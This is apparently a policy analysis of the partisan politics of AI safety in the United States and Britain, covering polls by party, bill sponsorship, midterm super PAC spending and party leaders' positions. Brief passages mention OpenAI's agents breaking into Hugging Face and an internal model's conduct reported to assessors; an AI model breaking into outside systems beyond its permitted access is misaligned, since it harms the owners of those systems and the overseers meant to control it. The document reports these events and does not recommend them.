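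The lack of authority is a more serious problem than the friendships. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, so it can't lose a fee by being critical. But OpenAI approves each member of Transluce's team and decides whether to grant requests for more access, and the two organizations have yet to settle the details of a fuller assessment planned for 2027. This gives Transluce a reason to be tactful if it wants to be invited back. Companies still have good reasons for some of these controls. METR reported in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, though the key only gave access to public models.

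Governments may also never see the most important findings. If Transluce discovered that an internal OpenAI model behaved like the one behind the Hugging Face break-in, it could not publish that result. The full report would go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the terms do not provide for sending a copy to CAISI or any other public body. OpenAI did let METR and Redwood write about an internal model in August, but what that model had done was already public knowledge by then.

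Assessors can therefore supply much of the expertise that governments lack, but not the legal power to demand information or act on it. A legislature could fix part of this cheaply by giving a public institute the right to read unredacted reports and forbidding companies to end an assessment because of its findings. The July version of the FRONTIER Act contains a narrower rule of this kind, which requires the verifier to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce.

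## Do voters divide by party over AI safety?

Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, but a law giving public institutes the right to inspect AI companies would still need some Republican support, because Trump could veto it. Republican voters are probably not the main obstacle, since majorities of both parties' supporters wanted rules for AI in polls from 2025 and 2026. But Democrats have become much keener than Republicans to slow AI down, and the parties disagree about which companies and governments to trust.

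### Worry and the speed of development

Republicans used to worry about AI more than Democrats did. The Pew Research Center has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. In 2023, about 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats were more concerned. By June 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were (Anderson and Bishop, 2025, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*).

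In a University of Massachusetts Amherst poll in April 2025, 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans believed that AI would threaten the future of humanity (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025, *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*).

In 2026 pollsters more often asked about the pace of AI. Fox News asked in January whether the use of AI was moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace, and 64% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans chose "too quickly". Around the start of June, a poll for The Economist by YouGov (2026) found the parties only five points apart, at 71% and 66%. In early October the same pollsters asked whether AI was "advancing too quickly or too slowly", and 82% of Democrats but only 59% of Republicans answered "too quickly".

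Two September polls showed gaps between the parties of about the same size. AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research center at the University of Chicago, asked whether AI was developing too fast, not fast enough or at about the right pace, and 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said "too fast" (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). CBS News and YouGov asked what American AI companies should do about the speed of their research, and 68% of Democrats and 41% of Republicans said they should slow down or stop (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*).

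Between YouGov's June and October polls, the share answering "too quickly" rose by 11 points among Democrats and 15 among independents, but fell by 7 among Republicans. During that time, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Dario Amodei called for slower development, and Trump publicly rejected the idea. The pattern is consistent with the break-ins alarming people generally while Republicans took their lead from Trump. However, the June poll covered all adults and the October poll only registered voters, which may explain some of the change.

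Republicans who oppose slowing AI development may still fear losing control of AI. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, with similar shares in both parties. But Republicans cared more than Democrats about economic growth and competition with countries such as China, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026).

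### Support for rules

The parties usually differ less over whether to have rules. In a February 2026 Vanderbilt University poll, slightly more Republicans (61%) than Democrats (56%) favored regulating AI, according to Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations*. In a May Fox News poll, 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans said regulation should put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation, Balara (2026) reports in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*.

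The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for public oversight of AI, published a poll with more specific questions in June. Cawley (2026) reports in *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* that 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans wanted a guaranteed off switch, roughly what the AI Kill Switch Act would require. 87% of Democrats and 82% of Republicans said Congress should address loss of control, and 72% of each party supported mandatory safety tests before release.

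Gaps this small may be due to chance. If a poll includes 400 people from each party and each party is evenly split, the margin of error on the difference between the parties is 1.96 × √(0.25/400 + 0.25/400), or about seven points. So Vanderbilt's figures are not good evidence that Republicans want regulation more than Democrats do.

One poll on rules had a much larger gap between the parties. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) asked people from February to March 2026 whether the government had done too much, too little or about the right amount to regulate AI. 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans answered "too little". The question asks people to judge the government's record, and Republicans who want rules may not want to criticize Trump.

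In the Massachusetts poll, 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans agreed that the government should strictly regulate AI. Eichen and colleagues found that party had no significant effect once they took account of ideology, age, education and other characteristics. That finding offers limited reassurance, because ideology and party overlap heavily and a Republican senator has to win over Republican voters whatever the reason for their views.

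Republicans may also be warier of rules that let officials decide whether a model can be released. In another AI Policy Institute poll, 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans supported a formal government review of the most advanced models before their wide release, according to Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*. That 12-point gap contrasts with the parties' equal support for safety tests, which are quite a similar policy. The comparison is only suggestive because the questions come from separate polls, but some Republicans may accept a safety test while opposing giving officials the power to block a release.

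People can like AI and still want rules for it. In spring 2026, Fox News reported that 53% of Republicans had a favorable opinion of AI, while 61% of Democrats had an unfavorable one. Even among people who told Annenberg that AI would have a very positive effect on the country, 43% thought the government had done too little.

Local politicians divided by party before voters did. In 2022 and 2023 surveys of local officials, Republicans were significantly less supportive of regulating AI, according to *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025). At that time, Republican voters were more worried about AI than Democratic voters.

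### Whom voters trust

The party gap in attitudes to AI companies has grown since 2024. The Axios Harris Poll 100 scores the reputations of well-known companies. OpenAI's score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026, according to Axios' *GOP embraces AI over Dems*. The gaps for Meta, Nvidia and X widened too, but Anthropic's was only one point. Its dispute with the Trump administration may have kept Republicans from warming to it as they did to its rivals. A company's reputation also depends on things unrelated to catastrophe, so these scores are a rough guide to whether people trust it with dangerous technology.

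In September 2026, 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Pew asked in March 2025 whether people trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, and 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats did. More Democrats than Republicans trusted the European Union to do so, 54% compared with a third. Trump had been back in office for two months, so many people were probably thinking of him when they answered.

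The president's party may also affect how people feel about AI itself. In a daily tracking survey, Republican support for developing AI moved above Democratic support in December 2024, the month after Republicans won the presidency and Congress. *Support for AI Development* (2024), which describes the survey, suggests that people may support a powerful new technology more when their own party holds power. Pew's figures fit this explanation, since Republicans were the more worried party while Biden was president. If this explanation is right, the gaps should shrink or reverse under a Democratic president. British voters might show less of this pattern, because Conservative and Labour governments have both supported the AI Security Institute.

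Few Americans want the president to oversee AI. When Fox News asked voters in December 2025 who should do it, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. Annenberg's poll shows some support for a national rule, with 52% preferring the federal government to the states as the leading regulator. But Fox News reported that voters in January had little confidence that the federal government could regulate AI properly.

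Voters divide more clearly by party over international cooperation. In the May Fox poll, six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently. A treaty would need the votes of Republican senators whose supporters mostly prefer independent action.

Neither party has won the public's confidence. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% of adults trusted Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their own side would do better. Similarly, 33% of voters in an early March NBC News poll considered both parties inadequate on AI (The Washington Times, 2026).

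### The party gaps side by side

In the last column, D means that the figure was higher among Democrats and R that it was higher among Republicans.

| Subject | Poll and sample | Question | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worry about AI | UMass Amherst, April 2025, national sample | Will AI threaten humanity's future? | 60% | 53% | D 7 |
| | Pew, June 2025, 5,023 adults | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life? | 51% | 50% | D 1 |
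| | Fox News, January 2026, 1,005 registered voters | Is the use of AI moving too quickly? | 64% | 54% | D 10 |
| | Economist/YouGov, May 29–June 1, 2026, adults | Is AI advancing too quickly? | 71% | 66% | D 5 |
| | CBS/YouGov, September 2026, 2,051 adults | Should AI companies slow down or stop? | 68% | 41% | D 27 |
| | AP-NORC, September 2026, 2,140 adults | Is AI developing too fast? | 76% | 54% | D 22 |
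| | Economist/YouGov, October 2026, 1,381 registered voters | Is AI advancing too quickly? | 82% | 59% | D 23 |
| Support for rules | UMass Amherst, April 2025, national sample | Should government strictly regulate AI? | 66% | 54% | D 12 |
| | Vanderbilt, February 2026, 1,032 adults | Favor regulating AI? | 56% | 61% | R 5 |
| | Annenberg, February–March 2026, 1,330 adult citizens | Has government done too little to regulate AI? | 77% | 53% | D 24 |
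| | Fox News, May 2026, 1,002 registered voters | Put protecting the public before innovation? | 83% | 77% | D 6 |
| | AI Policy Institute, published June 2026, 1,007 likely voters | Does the industry need regulatory guardrails? | 82% | 77% | D 5 |
| Trust in AI companies | Axios Harris, 2026 | OpenAI's reputation | Score, not a share | Score, not a share | R 12 |
| | Axios Harris, 2026 | Anthropic's reputation | Score, not a share | Score, not a share | 1 |
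| Trust in government to regulate | Pew, March 2025, 3,605 adults | Trust the US to regulate AI effectively? | 36% | 54% | R 18 |

Until the summer of 2026, Republican and Democratic voters mostly differed little in their worry about AI and their support for rules, but they differed more on trust. By the autumn, they were further apart on how fast AI should develop than Pew had found them to be on trust in government. The polls on rules were taken before the Hugging Face break-in and Trump's rejection of a slowdown, so support for rules may since have split by party too.

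The partisan gap among voters over AI regulation did not clearly grow between 2024 and mid-2026. A memo by the advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) cites a January 2024 AI Policy Institute poll in which 77% of all voters and 75% of Republicans wanted the government to do more to regulate AI. In June 2026, 77% of Republicans told the same institute that the industry needed guardrails. The questions differ, but Republican support evidently did not fall sharply.

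### How much the agreement is worth

Some of the strongest results come from groups that want regulation. In *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026), the AI Policy Institute describes its mission as educating the public and policymakers about "the urgent need for public oversight of AI". Its sister organization, the AI Policy Network, lobbies for the AI Kill Switch Act. The institute polled 3,969 likely voters in eight states with competitive Senate races, and 81% preferred guardrails while 6% preferred no regulation. Even someone who would oppose most actual bills might choose guardrails over no regulation.

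A pollster can also combine several policies in one answer. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* describes another of the institute's polls, in which 73% supported an option that included safety measures, security standards and approval from a government board before deployment. Some of those respondents may have wanted the security standards but not the board.

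People can also support safety rules in a poll without giving anything up. Quinnipiac partly addressed this by asking whether companies should have to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 86% supported the requirement. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten voters preferred careful development to moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. Both questions described a drawback for the country or the industry, which people may accept more easily than one for themselves. In a Politico poll, 37% supported a new data center in their area, but only 23% did if it would add $5 to their monthly energy bill, and 12% if it would add $50, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*. Support for safety rules might fall in the same way if people expected to pay more for AI or wait longer for a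 new medicine.

Voters may also care more about other issues. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that 1,502 registered voters ranked AI last of 13 issues in September 2026. The poll was for a new organization launched by Alex Bores, an unsuccessful congressional candidate in New York whom the AI industry had campaigned against. The result is more believable because his group had no obvious reason to want AI ranked last. A member of Congress who ignores a popular AI bill may therefore lose few votes over it.

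People also mean different things by "worry about AI." In Annenberg's poll, 50% of employed Democrats and 32% of employed Republicans worried about losing their job or hours to AI. Part of the party gap over pace could therefore reflect concern about work more than about cyberattacks or loss of control. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

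Small changes in wording can matter more than party. When Quinnipiac asked whether companies should stop or slow development of powerful systems "until their safety can be evaluated", 77% chose one of those options. A week earlier, CBS asked without that condition, and only 55% chose either. Likewise, 73% of adults told Quinnipiac they were at least somewhat concerned about AI threatening human survival, but in YouGov's June poll only 22% agreed that everyone on Earth would die if anybody built a superintelligence. People can also oppose superintelligence without expecting it to kill them. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a study in which more than half of US voters opposed companies building it.

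### Would support survive a party fight?

Most of these questions describe a policy without naming its supporters. In a real campaign, voters hear which party supports a bill and which opposes it, and political scientists have found that many people then follow their party on subjects such as welfare. There is a hint of this in the answers to another question in Annenberg's poll. When asked whether Kamala Harris, Trump's Democratic opponent in 2024, would have handled AI regulation better than he had, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have. That 65-point gap was still the smallest on any of the eight subjects Annenberg asked about, compared with 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy.

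A question that asks people to compare two politicians does not show how much a party label would change support for a bill. To measure that, researchers have to give randomly chosen groups different versions of the same question. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) tested whether people excuse their own party by telling some participants about deceptive uses of AI by Democratic candidates and others about deceptive uses by Republicans. One group of 1,477 participants rated Republicans far more highly than Democrats, yet 41% of them agreed that the development and use of powerful AI should be "stopped immediately and forbidden for the time being". But the experiment did not vary which party had proposed a rule, so it does not show how a party label would affect support for one.

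Advocacy groups sometimes name the parties in survey questions without testing how much the names affect the answers. A questionnaire from the progressive group Demand Progress (2025) told respondents that Republicans wanted to stop states from regulating AI and that Democrats opposed including this in a defense bill. The group could have measured the effect by leaving the party names out of the question for half the respondents.

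Evidence is also limited on which descriptions of the danger persuade people. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) observes that comparatively little work has examined how hearing arguments about the risk changes people's minds. It surveyed people before and after a book talk at Harvard in March 2026, but it had no randomly assigned control group, and people who go to a book talk about AI risk are not typical of the public. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) briefs a national sample before asking for opinions. That should produce better-informed answers, but the answers may depend on which facts the briefing includes.

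In a good test, researchers would describe one concrete bill, such as one requiring government tests before release, and tell different respondents that it was proposed by Republicans in Congress, by Democrats, or by both, or name no party. They could also vary whether the description stressed a biological attack, loss of control or jobs, and whether it said the bill would raise prices.

Such a test needs many more people than an ordinary poll. If 75% of Republicans support the bill when it has no party label, researchers would need about 1,200 Republicans for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point change. Testing just the four sponsor versions would take 4,800 Republicans and as many Democrats. If Republican support fell sharply when the sponsor was a Democrat but held up when the parties sponsored the bill jointly, the SAFE AI Act's Republican sponsor would be helping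 it beyond casting her own vote.

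## Do parties and their leaders divide over AI safety?

American party leaders are further apart on AI safety than the members of Congress who write the bills. President Trump and Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, say people exaggerate the danger, while several leading Democrats want safety to be one of their party's main promises. But Republicans have helped write three of the five proposals that would let an official stop a model. Each party is also arguing internally about what to do.

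### The vote of 99 to 1

On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from Trump's budget bill. The House had already passed the bill with a ten-year version of the moratorium. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, presents the moratorium as a narrowly avoided disaster that would have erased the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

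Neither vote shows much about what lawmakers thought of catastrophic risk. The House passed the whole budget, including taxes and health spending, by 215 votes to 214, with no Democrats in favor. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican representative from Georgia, said afterward that she had not known the moratorium was in it.

In the Senate, Ted Cruz had negotiated a five-year compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a fellow Republican. When she withdrew, Cruz voted with almost everyone else to remove the moratorium, but he kept campaigning for one national rule. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep the moratorium. In September 2026, Tillis disputed Trump's claim that the danger from AI was a "hoax" and proposed that the industry write rules, some of which Congress could put into law, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*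 (2026).

### Who sponsors the safety bills

None of the main safety bills had reached the floor of either chamber by early December 2026, so sponsorship is the best available evidence of where members stand. The table counts the lawmakers who put each proposal forward.

| Proposal | Republicans | Democrats | Main power |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | 3 | 3 | Emergency orders |
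| FRONTIER Act, November revision | 0 | 1 | Corrective orders and pauses |
| AI Kill Switch Act | 1 | 1 | Shutdown after an incident |
| SAFE AI Act | 1 | 2 | Blocking a release |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | 1 | 1 | Federal testing |
| MONITOR Act | 0 | 1 | Licensing |
| Sanders-Casar bill | 0 | 1, plus Sanders, an independent | Ban on superintelligence |

Republicans have joined bills on testing and emergencies but not the licensing bill or the ban. Celeste Maloy of Utah went furthest by helping to write the SAFE AI Act. Few Republicans have joined these bills, and sponsors often look for a partner from the other party to make a bill look more likely to pass, so one Republican sponsor does not show that many other Republicans would vote for it.

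Republicans and Democrats have worked together on catastrophic AI risks since at least 2024. That year, two Republican senators, Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran of Kansas, joined the Democrat Jack Reed and the independent Angus King to propose oversight of future frontier models. Romney warned of "enormous risks to national security and our humanity at large" in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, published by Reed's office. More recently, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, wrote jointly to the White House to ask for a comprehensive approach to AI safety and cyberattacks, according to the committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*.

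The parties have found it easier to agree that there is a problem than to agree on a law. Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, worked with Cruz on a bill through the summer of 2026. By late September the talks had stalled, and Cruz said he was "frustrated" (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cantwell, who was not part of the talks, opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was weak.

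### Republicans against their own White House

The White House argues for light rules partly on the grounds that the worst dangers are speculative. When a Democrat asked Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, about AI that improves itself, Kratsios replied that regulating "hypothetical harms" would hurt the AI economy, according to Transformer's *The AI midterm races to watch*. Speaker Johnson said in September that companies "can self-police" and that a moratorium on AI development would make America lose its lead over China. Representative Brian Babin of Texas similarly argues in the Washington Examiner that winning the race depends on smart policy and not on government control (*Trump sees the China threat*, 2026).

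Trump accepts government power over AI companies but objects to Congress writing down when a president may use it and how. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, and that the government already has "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies. He had used such power in June, when his administration made Anthropic withdraw two models. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was glad that the administration was testing models informally but wanted "a little more process around it". Hawley and his Democratic co-sponsor, Richard Blumenthal, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their testing bill, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

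Other Republicans object to Washington overriding the states. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida argued in late 2025 that an executive order cannot displace state laws, and he proposed state protections for children and consumers as well as limits on data centers. Little of his program deals with catastrophe. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah who used to work at Google, addressed it more directly with a bill to make frontier developers publish safety plans. The White House told Utah's senators in February 2026 that the bill was "unfixable", and the legislature did not pass it. The administration was willing to oppose members of its own party over a disclosure bill milder than the law already in force in California.

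Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas, who co-wrote the AI Kill Switch Act, tries to reconcile safety with his party's aim of beating China. He titled his essay for a series on the 2028 election "Republicans can help America win the AI race safely". This argument may persuade more Republicans than a warning about extinction, because it doesn't require them to say that Trump is wrong about the race.

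Populists on the right are more hostile to the industry. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Bernie Sanders both spoke at the "Pro-Human AI Assembly" in Washington in September. *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* (Janssen, 2026) attributes such unlikely alliances to a growing backlash against AI. The conservative Institute for Family Studies and the progressive Public Citizen also supported the September letter, signed by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), that asked Senate leaders for binding safety standards. Groups outside Congress can agree on this more easily than members can because the groups do not need Trump's endorsement in a primary.

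### Democrats on catastrophe, jobs and corporate power

Democrats also disagreed with one another over the June draft that became the FRONTIER Act. House Democrats' commission on AI said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment", according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). Ted Lieu, one of the commission's leaders, stressed that the group spoke only for itself. By September the party's House leader, Hakeem Jeffries, was citing Trahan's work as an example of what Democrats were doing on AI. The dispute was mainly about preempting state laws, so Trahan's November revision may have eased the disagreement.

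Democrats disagree more deeply about which harm matters most. Trahan wants Congress to start with catastrophic risk, where she sees an "emerging bipartisan consensus". Axios reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts has proposed taxing AI companies and data centers, and has investigated how data centers affect electricity bills. Sanders wants the federal government to own a 50% stake in the major AI firms and hold seats on their boards, partly to block decisions that hurt the public. Trump has also talked about giving the public a stake, which puts him closer to Sanders on ownership than to many Republicans.

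Unions want both parties to do more for workers. In Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026), Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the country's largest union federation, complained of "a dearth of leadership" in putting workers first. Another union leader criticized Governor Gavin Newsom's order to study AI's effects, saying workers needed action rather than research.

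Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, expect Democrats to divide in more complicated ways than moderates against progressives. One party insider told them: "There is no plan. It's just various tribes warring in the dark." Progressives want moratoriums and protection for workers, while Democrats closer to business prefer to control the pace of advanced AI without banning it. Others would begin with popular measures, such as making the states' disclosure rules national. A group close to the safety lobby wants independent audits of frontier models and limits on chip exports.

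Concern about jobs can help AI safety, since a candidate can campaign on both. Abdul El-Sayed, who won Michigan's Senate race, called AI the most important issue and tied it to jobs and affordability, but he also wants a cabinet-level AI agency and a ban on superintelligence. A combined program is harder to pass, though, because a Republican who would vote for testing may not vote for a tax on AI companies. Such a tax would also do little to stop a model from escaping its developer's control.

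### Hickenlooper's letter to the leadership rivals

After Democrats won the Senate in November, Chuck Schumer, their leader since 2017, and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland competed to become majority leader. On November 19, Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked both candidates for a plan on AI. He wrote that the Senate was acting too slowly and that the next leader should have a "day-one plan for responsible regulation" (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026).

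Hickenlooper wanted the plan to support outside evaluation of models, reduce cyber and biological risks, and set clear rules for holding companies accountable. He also asked the leaders to consider banning recursive self-improvement, so that AI systems could not advance beyond people's ability to control them. He did not say which official should have the power to stop a model or what evidence the official would need. The bills before Congress differ on these points, so a leader could accept everything in the letter and still support any of several bills.

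Sen. John Hickenlooper's views do not fit neatly on one side of the Democratic Party. He supports racing China but would regulate frontier models like nuclear weapons and airplanes (Gioino, 2026, *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line*). He also wants data centers to pay for their own grid upgrades.

The letter includes a proposal for a Senate select committee on AI, a special panel outside the permanent committees. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico had called for one in September, arguing that Congress needed a dedicated panel to coordinate its work (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). In a separate letter, Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona listed subjects the committee should cover, including national security, workers, children, elections and energy.

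Senate Democrats were still debating how to move quickly, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026). A select committee could hire technical staff and question companies whose activities fall under several committees. But setting one up takes time, and the permanent committees may not want to share control of AI bills. Unless the Senate let the new panel write legislation, its proposals would still have to go through those committees. Gallego's list is also broad, and a panel that studies everything about AI could easily neglect catastrophic risks.

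Schumer's work on AI did not lead to a law on frontier models. In 2023 he and three other senators, two of them Republicans, held private forums on AI with executives and researchers. Their 2024 report left legislation to the existing committees.

Luján and Gallego both asked for a bipartisan committee. Hickenlooper presented his committee as a way of "positioning Democrats as the party Americans trust" and called the next two years an "audition" for the presidential election. This framing gives Democratic leaders a reason to act, but Republicans may not want to help pass a bill that Democrats plan to campaign on in 2028.

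### Likely presidential candidates

Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Where the candidates stand on AI*, sees clear dividing lines among the front-runners for 2028, but possible candidates have avoided taking a side on some questions. Axios asked Democrats about Sanders's push for a pause, and about half did not respond, including Kamala Harris, Newsom and Pete Buttigieg (*2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*, 2026). Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Ro Khanna were the only possible candidates who had supported pausing data centers. Rahm Emanuel, a former mayor of Chicago, replied, "A pause is fine — but then what?" He wanted to use the time to plan how to meet America's energy needs, which is a separate problem from controlling AI models.

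Governors have clearer records because they have had to sign or veto bills. Newsom vetoed a stricter bill before signing a weaker one, and JB Pritzker of Illinois also signed a law. Neither law gives any official the power to stop a model, so neither governor has had to answer the question that a president faces.

Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona puts the economy first, writing in *The AI Race America Needs to Win* (2026) that if there is a race, its finish line must be "creating economic opportunity for all Americans". On the Republican side, Vice President JD Vance dismissed worries about safety at the 2025 Paris summit. If DeSantis ran again, he would offer Republican voters an alternative on state powers, but his record is mostly about children and consumers. Candidates in either party's primary could therefore argue vigorously about AI while barely discussing catastrophe.

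### What the campaign groups spent

Much of the AI money in the 2026 midterms went through super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates. Leading the Future, the main industry group, wants one federal law to replace state rules. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman together gave $25 million. Public First, the group's main rival, supports stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave Public First's advocacy arm $20 million, so AI companies and their executives financed both sides.

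Each group supported politicians from both parties so that its cause would not depend on which party won. Leading the Future ran one super PAC for Democrats and another for Republicans. Public First's advocacy arm had ties to a Republican, a Democratic and a bipartisan super PAC, according to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026).

By November 6, AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million on the midterms. Gage attributes $27.9 million of this to the industry's side and $44.4 million to groups that wanted more safety or tighter control of the companies. These sums are small for American elections. Elon Musk alone contributed more than $400 million to midterm campaigns, according to *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026).

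Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act and lost his race for Congress. But in November the group lost the only competitive race it had entered, in South Carolina, according to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026). Two other groups attacked politicians over AI directly, and all the candidates they opposed lost. Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group, opposed six, and the Guardrails Alliance, which targeted members of both parties, opposed five.

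### Did AI win the midterms?

Trahan thinks it is "obvious that candidates who promised rules on AI won". She cites the local votes against data centers and an exit poll. Likewise, The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victories at least partly to their use of voters' anxiety about AI and technology.

Hashim disagrees about the cause. He thinks AI decided some local races and ballot measures but not most people's votes. Irwin and colleagues take a position in between and suggest that AI touched on issues that mattered to voters, such as the economy and corruption. Gardner's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, treats AI's part in the campaign, its part in voters' decisions and the result's effect on policy as separate subjects. This distinction is useful because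 an election can change AI policy even if no voter was thinking about AI.

The groups' records do not prove that the issue of AI changed votes. Campaign groups choose their races, and they like to back winners. Democrats also won almost everywhere, so a Republican whom Tomorrow Together attacked might have lost anyway. If each of the 11 losing candidates already had a 90% chance of defeat, the chance that all 11 would lose even if the ads had no effect would be 0.9^11, or about 31%. It would be higher if a national swing affected them all. Bores's defeat is equally weak evidence that voters disliked his law, because he was running in a crowded primary.

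Curi reports that Public First and Leading the Future spent more than $50 million in nearly 50 races, but that their television and digital ads largely avoided AI. Such ads may help elect candidates who favor the industry or safety, but their success does not show what voters think about AI. The Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together ads were a better test because they did mention AI. To measure their effect, researchers would need to compare the swing in those districts with the swing in similar districts that had no such ads, or show the ads to a random group of voters.

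The exit poll is stronger evidence, but it doesn't show that voters were worried about catastrophe. In the poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote. The question combined two subjects, so a voter worried about power bills would have given the same answer as one worried about AI escaping human control. Voters had also ranked AI last of 13 issues in September. The industry lost 40 of 41 ballot measures, but those were about data centers.

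Hashim's reading of how people voted is therefore the most convincing, but his forecast for legislation is bolder. He expects a law stronger than the July FRONTIER Act within the first few months of 2027, including mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models. He argues that defeated Republicans will feel freer to oppose Trump, and that companies will resist less because they expect a Democratic president in 2028. Both arguments are plausible, but Irwin and colleagues' account of the Democrats' divisions suggests that a larger majority may also have more disagreements to settle. Trump also keeps his veto, as Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*.

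### Labour and the Conservatives

In Britain, a party's position has depended more on whether it was in government. As prime minister, the Conservative Rishi Sunak warned that AI might cause human extinction but said Britain would "not rush to regulate". Labour, then in opposition, wanted a law requiring companies to share their test results, and its 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. Once in office, Labour kept the voluntary arrangement and delayed its AI bill.

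Some individual Conservatives have meanwhile moved in the opposite direction. Viscount Camrose, who was Sunak's AI minister, now supports ControlAI's call for binding regulation. Lord Holmes, another Conservative, introduced a bill to create an AI regulator while his own party was in power and reintroduced it under Labour. Ministers of both parties seem to prefer voluntary agreements when they have to deal with the companies themselves.

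Unlike Trump, Sunak and Andy Burnham publicly accepted that people could lose control of advanced AI. Their parties have argued more about when to legislate than about whether the danger is real. A British government with a secure majority can pass a bill without opposition votes, so the lack of an AI law is a choice by Labour's leaders.

### How many Republicans a safety law needs

In the United States, party leaders are beginning to make AI safety a party cause, but members of each party are still divided over it. In September, Touchberry (2026) found in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* that Democrats generally favored heavier rules but that members of both parties were "all over the map". Democrats have since gained more reason to claim the issue. They turned to it in December, after a scandal over Nvidia's chips and China, according to the Associated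 Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

Divisions among Republicans matter most for passing a law. If Democrats end up with 56 senators, they will need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end debate on most bills, and Hawley, Rounds and a few colleagues might provide them. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers, so Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and, if they hold 261 House seats, 29 Republican representatives. Nobody has yet found 11 Republican senators willing to defy Trump on AI safety, so unless he changes his mind, a law would have to be one he would sign.
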